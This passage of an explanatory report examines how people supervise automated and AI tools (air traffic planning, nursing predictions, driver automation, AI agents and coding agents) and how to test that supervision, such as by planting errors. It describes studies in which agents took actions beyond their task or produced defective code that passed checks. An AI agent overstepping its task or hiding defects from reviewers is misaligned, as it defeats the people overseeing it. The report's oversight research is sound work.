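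Bedford also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture indicated and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. Bedford said SMART's predictions could have helped planners route flights around it. The FAA could check this by running the tool on the data available that morning. A fair test would also run it on a series of ordinary days and count how often it would have sent flights around storms that never arrived.

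Hank Johnson, a Democrat from Georgia, asked Bedford which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. According to MeriTalk, Bedford replied that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project and that SMART was separate from controllers' systems, but he named no specific benchmarks. The separation is a good reason to think a wrong suggestion will not directly cause a collision. It supports the decision to learn from using SMART in service, but it doesn't establish what the FAA is trying to learn or what result would make the agency stop.

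### What the FAA reported

NASA's summary of its own rerouting tool shows that evaluators of a planning tool can report much more. NASA had four years, and the summary promotes the tool to the FAA and airlines, but most of the summary's figures come from the kinds of records SMART's staff could also keep.

| Measure | FAA's announced results for SMART | NASA's summary of its tool |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 10 minutes saved per flight, for 180 flights | Nearly an hour of total delay saved across the region's airports per rerouted flight |
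| Suggestions made | None | 3,870 possible reroutes in one year at Houston |
| Suggestions accepted | None | 62 per cent airline approval |
| Accuracy against the old system | None | Better departure-time predictions at every airport evaluated |
| Poor suggestions that reviewers caught | None | None |
| Workload, situation awareness and trust | None | None |
| Losses of separation in affected sectors | None | None |

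The acceptance rate would be the easiest to add, because each suggestion passes through several offices that could record a decision. If local managers accepted 98 per cent of suggestions, however, the advice might be excellent or the managers might have stopped checking it. The FAA could find out which by inserting a few poor but harmless suggestions and counting how many each office stopped. It would also learn whether the later offices catch errors that the first one missed or assume that somebody has already checked.

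The bottom two rows matter even though SMART is separate from controllers' systems. The FAA lists better situational awareness for controllers among SMART's benefits, and SPAM-style questions could test that claim. If SMART's plans send more aircraft through a sector, the controller there will have less time to recover from a mistake, even if they never see the tool. An evaluator could compare traffic levels, workload ratings and losses of separation in sectors that gain traffic with those in sectors that don't.

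The early extension made such comparisons harder. Until 10 November, most of the 22 centres lacked SMART's advice, so the FAA could have compared them with the centres that had it over the same weeks. Now it can compare centres only with their own past, when the weather and airline schedules were different. It could restore the comparison by withholding the advice at randomly chosen centres on randomly chosen days. That would be unsafe if controllers relied on SMART to separate aircraft, but if it is only a planning aid, as the FAA says, the main drawback would be some extra delay.

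## Which methods transfer to hospitals, driving and the supervision of AI agents

NASA's measures would suit SMART because, like the tool NASA evaluated, it suggests routes to people who plan air traffic. Hospitals, carmakers and software companies also need to know how well people work with a tool that is usually right, but their work is less like a controller's. Before borrowing a method, they have to check whether it relies on something they lack.

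### Four conditions

Control rooms come close to meeting four conditions that make evaluation easier. Evaluators can soon tell whether a decision was right, since radar shows within minutes whether two aircraft came too close. Operators hold licences and keep training, so the crews in a test resemble those on shift. The tool that goes into service is the same one that passed the test, and it is tested again after a significant change. Simulators let evaluators stage dangerous events without endangering anyone.

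| Method | Answers known in time | Licensed operators | Unchanged tool | Events can be staged | Outside the control room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload and trust ratings | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for comparisons over time | Not needed | Carry over, for comparing designs |
| Awareness questions | Needed at the moment of asking | Needed, to settle what people should know | Needed, since questions refer to its displays | Not needed | Questions do not carry over; the technique needs rebuilding |
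| Staged failures | The tester knows the answer | Not needed | Result holds for one version | Needed | Carry over |
| Counting checks | The tester must know which checks matter | Not needed | Result holds for one version | Helpful | Need rebuilding for each task |
| Calibration scores | Needed | Not needed | Result holds for one version | Helpful | Carry over if somebody can label the answers |
| Human error probabilities | Needed | Needed | Needed | Helpful | Do not carry over |
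| Whole-system tests | Needed | Needed, or a sample of the real users | Result holds for one version | Needed | Procedure carries over; scenarios and pass marks need rebuilding |

Procedures transfer better than the numbers they produce. A tester who plants an error knows the right answer, whoever the operator is, and an update to the tool only limits how long the result stays valid. Analysts measure or judge a human error probability in one setting to reuse it in another, so the settings need to be similar. CARA's low error probability for responding to a unique and trusted signal assumes a certified controller, a familiar alarm and a task that stays the same for years. None of these conditions holds for a developer checking an AI agent's work. The structure of the calculation is still useful, including THERP's levels of dependence and the separate term in IDHEAS for running out of time,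 but an analyst would need new data to fill it in.

Evaluators have to rewrite awareness questions for each new field, because each question is about something specific, such as which of two aircraft is lower. They could ask a nurse which patient's heart rate has been rising, or a developer which files an agent has changed. An expert has to decide what the person should know, and evaluators need a record to check the answers against.

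Anyone can collect workload and trust ratings in any setting, but the ratings remain as weak a guide to safety as they were in air traffic control.

### Hospitals

Nurses and doctors are licensed, as air traffic controllers are, but hospitals learn late whether a prediction was right, and treatment can make it hard to tell. If a tool warns that a patient is about to collapse and a nurse prevents it, the warning looks false in the records. Evaluators also can't give false predictions to nurses who are caring for real patients. They can avoid both problems by using past cases with known outcomes.

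In a study published in June 2025, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University applied the testing of joint systems, which Woods helped to found, to nursing. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the design. In the study, 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past patients' vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Some cases included only these data. Others added an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations that pointed out relevant data, or both. The predictions ranged from right to badly wrong.

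The researchers scored how well the ratings separated emergencies from other patients. They report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading.

A loss of more than 100 per cent means that participants are, on average, more concerned about the patients who are not in danger than about the emergencies. Suppose that without AI their average concern is 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A 60 per cent improvement widens the gap to 4.8. A 100 per cent loss closes it, so the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. A 120 per cent loss makes the gap −0.6.

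Participants working alone had easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong, so its misleading predictions led them into errors they could have avoided. The AI's error made the person more likely to err on the same case, which matters when two searchers, such as a controller and a tool, look for the same conflicts. Adding annotations to explain a prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction.

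The study is also a good argument against reporting an average. Suppose a hospital's tool were as good as the study's best predictions in 95 per cent of cases and as bad as its worst in the other 5 per cent. With a gain of 60 per cent and a loss of 110 per cent, the average change would be

0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 110 = 51.5 per cent better.

A hospital that looked only at this figure would buy the tool, even though its nurses could no longer tell an emergency from a stable case for one patient in twenty. AI Frontiers recommends reporting the results separately for cases where the AI excels, struggles and fails.

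The study had 462 participants, far more than the 20 to 30 in this group's usual projects. But only 12 were licensed nurses, too few to show whether experience protects against bad predictions, so the dispute over whether laboratory findings hold for licensed crews applies here too. Participants also judged each patient from a screen and couldn't ask a colleague or look again an hour later. The study therefore measures how far a prediction sways a first judgement, but can't show how often a ward would catch a resulting mistake.

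Evidence from working wards is scarce. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reviewed 13 reports on AI systems that carry out nursing tasks, and only two had tested nurses and AI together in live work. None had evaluated what happens after an AI error. Hospitals can't rely on a developer's accuracy figures instead. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that later proved less accurate than its marketing had suggested. A tool can fail the condition of staying the same even if its software doesn't change, because a new hospital has different patients and keeps its records differently.

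AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, points out in a brief on diagnostic safety that hospitals often introduce AI tools to lighten clinicians' load, but that clinicians may have to check the output less carefully to get that benefit. It also warns that clinicians' own skills may decline if they depend on the tools for a long time. An hour's test can't capture either effect, so evaluators would need to repeat tests over months, some of them without the AI.

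### Driving

Partial automation, known as level 2, steers the car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Drivers hold licences, but most countries don't test them on supervising automation, and manufacturers can change the software after the car is sold. Simulators can stage hazards for drivers much as they do for controllers.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) compares the same kinds of driving with and without automation in a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

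| Measure | Change with partial automation | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | +0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Other activities, in simulators | +0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Other activities, on real roads | +0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

With automation, drivers' workload barely changed, but they looked away noticeably more. A difference of 0.51 means that the average driver with automation looked away more than about 70 per cent of drivers without it did. Workload scores alone would not have shown this increase.

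The workload result also depended on how workload was measured. Drivers rated manual driving as harder, but the difference was not significant. In studies that gave them a second task in both modes, they rated manual driving clearly harder, by 0.58. Bodily signals showed no difference. Reaction times to a signal that appeared every few seconds suggested that automation was slightly more demanding. But a slow response may come from an overloaded driver or from one who has stopped paying attention. Vasta and Biondi advise against using such reaction times without ratings or bodily measures to help interpret them.

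Gaze measurement transfers better to driving, and its results are the most reliable. There were signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished for workload and for other activities, but not for gaze. Evaluators still need a standard for how much looking away is too much, and that standard is far stricter for a car than for a radar screen. The formula for how many events an operator misses when looking at random moments shows the difference. If a hazard leaves 3 seconds to react, a driver who looks up every second on average misses 5 per cent of such hazards, and one who looks up every 2 seconds misses 22 per cent. For an air traffic conflict that stays visible for 5 minutes, the same change would make no detectable difference. The formula treats every look as momentary, which exaggerates the danger to a driver who watches the road most of the time, but the difference between the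 two jobs is real.

Results from full-scope simulation may not hold in real settings, as studies of driving show. When the automation was on, drivers in simulators took up other activities much more, while drivers on real roads did so hardly more than before. Only three samples came from simulators, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Drivers may feel freer to look at a phone when they can't crash. On real roads, an experimenter in the passenger seat may have discouraged them from doing so, in which case neither kind of study shows what people do alone on a familiar commute.

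Experience also affects how drivers respond to automation. In one study, only drivers who already knew the automation found it less demanding than manual driving, and in others the experienced users engaged more in other tasks. A test that recruits newcomers, as many do, may therefore overestimate how carefully the same people will supervise the automation a year later. The NRC's rule that crews should train until their performance stops improving accounts for improvement with practice, but not for the possibility that drivers' supervision gets worse.

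### People and AI on the same decision

Research on AI advice in general now includes hundreds of experiments comparing people with and without help, which air traffic control lacks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published from 2020 to mid-2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

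People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. For the hotel reviews, the formula for ideally combining two judges gives only about 73.4 per cent, if half the reviews were fake and the judges' errors were independent. People whose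 accuracy was close to chance could therefore hardly have improved on the AI, and they had many chances to replace its correct answers with wrong ones.

Comparing the combination with the better of the two is slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by chance. If people and the AI were equally good, and each score were as uncertain as an average over 50 participants, the higher score would exceed the true level by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. That could account for part of the 0.23 but hardly for the 0.54.

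The same researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the results, with small checks by the researchers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of people or AI alone (by 0.35). This shortfall is larger than the earlier one, but the margins of error overlap, so it is not evidence that the shortfall has grown. The results do suggest that more capable AI has not by itself solved the problem of combining it with people.

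In the new analysis, dividing a task between the person and the AI was associated with better results than other arrangements. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, though they had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these are associations among very different experiments.

For an evaluator, their most important finding may be that only 171 of the 1,955 results also included the AI working alone. The rest can show that a tool helps people, but not whether adding people improves on the tool alone, which a hospital or software company has to know before it relies on human review as a safeguard.

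### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading files, sending messages or spending money, and the person's job shifts from deciding to supervising. Many agents ask permission before they act. Evaluators can treat these requests like a conflict predictor's alerts and measure how often people wrongly approve or refuse them.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying airport lounge access. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model approved 8 harmless actions and passed the other 10 to the person. A third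 group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

People who had to approve every action blocked only 59.6 per cent of those that went beyond the task, along with 5.9 per cent of the necessary ones. Signal detection is easy to apply here because the researcher had labelled every action, and it gives this group a d′ of about 1.8. With a model's help, a second group reached about 2.0 and answered barely half as many requests. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because it had referred all 7 excessive actions to people, and a model in service would miss some.

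People who set rules in advance were protected least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions as they came up, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. All three groups reported feeling in control, and the ratings from the group that blocked least were not reliably different from the others. A company that measured only how users felt would have had no basis for choosing between the designs.

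The labels are open to dispute, however. Thirty of the 34 people in the first group let the agent phone the airport, unasked, to confirm the flight. They may have been careless, or they may have welcomed the call. Excluding that action lowers the share of excessive actions the group approved from 40 to 32 per cent. Yan therefore separates whether the task required an action from whether the person would want the agent to take it. Air traffic control has no comparable distinction, because a controller's preferences don't change the minimum separation between aircraft.

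Errors may also lean in one direction. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people gave agents too much access to their data far more often than too little. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they supervise agents depends on the risk of the task and on trust, but also on time and fatigue. The practitioners cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. An ideal monitor would consider this too, since a mistake that can be reversed in a minute justifies far fewer checks than one that deletes a database.

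### Reviewing an agent's code

Programmers now often supervise agents that write whole features. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used staged failures to study this supervision. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, wrong and visibly failing the automatic checks in two, and wrong but passing the checks in the other two. Wrong code can also pass checks in real projects, and the researchers had told participants that passing did not guarantee a correct solution.

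Participants missed the hidden defect in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was therefore no use as a warning, but participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide when compared with each person's usual level.

Only some of the methods for measuring attention carried over. Eye movement patterns, heart rate and breathing did not reliably separate caught defects from missed ones, but time on task did. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Longer stretches without typing also went with success, perhaps because people were reading and thinking. The general measures of gaze may have failed because they ignored what the person was looking at. The Berlin group's approach was to list the readings that would expose a false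 diagnosis. The counterpart in code is a list of test inputs that would expose the defect, which an evaluator would have to draw up anew for every task.

Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. Familiarity with agents didn't matter. The figures are rough, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they suggest that a company should choose reviewers for their ability to do the work themselves.

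*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output of code changes with AI within twelve months. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
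| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The shares understate the shift because the company's total number of changes had grown 3.1 times. For every 100 changes at the start, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for each original 100, and about 99 had no human review, roughly nine times as many. People were still reviewing more changes than before, but much of the extra reviewing was approval without comment.

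The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. This encouraging result could mean that the agents' code was sound and close human reading had become less necessary, that automated review caught what people used to catch, or that defects were still undiscovered. He and colleagues point out that reversals do not capture incidents, maintenance problems or defects that nobody has found yet. They observed the whole company for more than two years but could not tell how many errors reviewers let through because, unlike evaluators in a simulator, they had not planted any.

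Reviewers may not be independent of the tools they check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide the review. If the reviewer's AI misreads a requirement in the same way as the agent that wrote the code, the review adds little, just as comparing two displays won't reveal an outdated flight plan if both rely on it.

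Logs of ordinary sessions have a similar limitation. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real exchanges between developers and coding agents, users interrupted or corrected the agent on about half of their prompts. The users were clearly not passive, but their corrections record only the errors they noticed.

### When the tool changes, varies and resists scoring

Developers replace the models behind their agents every few months or faster. AI Frontiers describes a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which developers using AI took 19 per cent longer to finish their tasks but believed they had been faster. Using data up to April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised each developer's monthly output of code changes by nearly half. The studies measured different things in different people, but the 2025 figure is still too old to use for planning work with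 today's agents.

Even establishing what an update did is hard. He and his colleagues tried to separate the effects of three new models released during their study. To test the method, they added an invented release in a month with no new model, and its estimated effect was as large as those of the real ones. Use of AI was rising so steeply across the company that any date seemed to mark an improvement. They reported that they could not separate the effects of the versions.

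An evaluator who wants a figure for each version therefore needs a test that is easy to repeat. Showing that people catch at least nine in ten of a tool's errors takes about 30 people who aren't expecting an error and who all catch it. For a model that changes monthly, that is about 360 people a year, more than a research laboratory could manage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in agents' output during ordinary work, and treating a miss as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a change of duties or retraining. A company whose 100 reviewers each met one planted defect a month could estimate their monthly catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. It would have to remove any missed defects before release.

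Planted failures would soon stop working as a test in a nuclear simulator, because crews grow suspicious after the first one. Programmers may relax faster. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. If alertness fades that quickly, planting one defect a month would do little to make programmers suspicious of the next. However, the 11 tasks came from only six people, and participants overall did better in the second half of the session, after seeing their results from the first.

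The deeper reason fixed error probabilities don't carry over is that an agent's tasks vary so much. A reactor operator closes the same valve in every test, but an agent may rename a file one minute and rewrite a payment system the next. Across the six tasks in the same experiment, participants resolved between 8 and 75 per cent of hidden defects. If an agent introduced such a defect in 1 change out of 50, one would get past the reviewer about once in 200 changes on the easiest task and once in 54 on the hardest. An average over the six would only reflect which tasks the researchers chose. Companies can do better if they group an agent's actions by how much harm they could do and whether they can be reversed, then test supervision separately for each group.

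This would also match what developers want. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers asked for limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of its actions or a way to undo them in 59 per cent of the answers about giving agents more freedom. The survey also points to a modest use for workload ratings. Developers who found supervision more demanding were more likely to say that they approved code they didn't fully understand. Both answers are self-reports, so the link may partly reflect how candid people were, but a manager could still use a rising rating to decide where to plant errors.

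Scoring is the hardest condition to replace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 74 per cent of 86 agent systems in use relied mainly on human evaluation. The people who supply the scores may overlook the same hidden defects as the people under test. Planted errors avoid this because the tester knows the answer, but they measure only how well people catch the kinds of error the tester thought of. For everything else, evaluators need expert judges and should measure how far the judges agree, as Project Bluebird did with its instructors.

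When tasks have known answers, a single measure can combine the quality of an agent's work with the burden on its supervisors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a method called READY, which calculates how much of an agent's work people must review for the result to reach a chosen reliability. Two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy without review, but to reach the same 76 per cent target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. The first system would therefore take up about a third more of its reviewers' time.

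Licensing has no counterpart yet in the supervision of AI agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes something close to it for companies that use AI to develop AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of finished work, and the people responsible would have to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they couldn't, work that depended on it would stop until they could. The questions would serve the same purpose as the awareness questions in a control room, but auditors would write new ones for each piece of work. Bodkin and colleagues compare the idea with the certification of nuclear operators, but concede that reactors, unlike AI models, rest on well-understood principles. Nobody has yet tested whether people who pass such an audit catch more errors, though it would be easy to find out by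 planting defects in the same people's work.

### The European duty to guard against over-reliance

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let overseers understand what the system can and can't do, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. High-risk uses include the triage of emergency patients. Cars come mostly under separate vehicle law, and the Act's high-risk list doesn't include agents that write ordinary business software.

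An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as machinery. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports the new dates.

Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. It doesn't specify how much awareness is enough either, but the evidence suggests that a warning in the manual isn't. Most of the Berlin students who had only been warned still missed the diagnostic aid's first silent failure, while most of those who had met such failures in training noticed it. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that the checks were incomplete and still handed over defective code with confidence.

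A provider that took the duty seriously would let overseers experience some of the system's errors during training, then plant other errors and count how many the overseers caught. Emergency triage would be a good place to start, because hospitals have many old cases with known outcomes, and the nursing study has already shown how to vary the AI's predictions from right to badly wrong.
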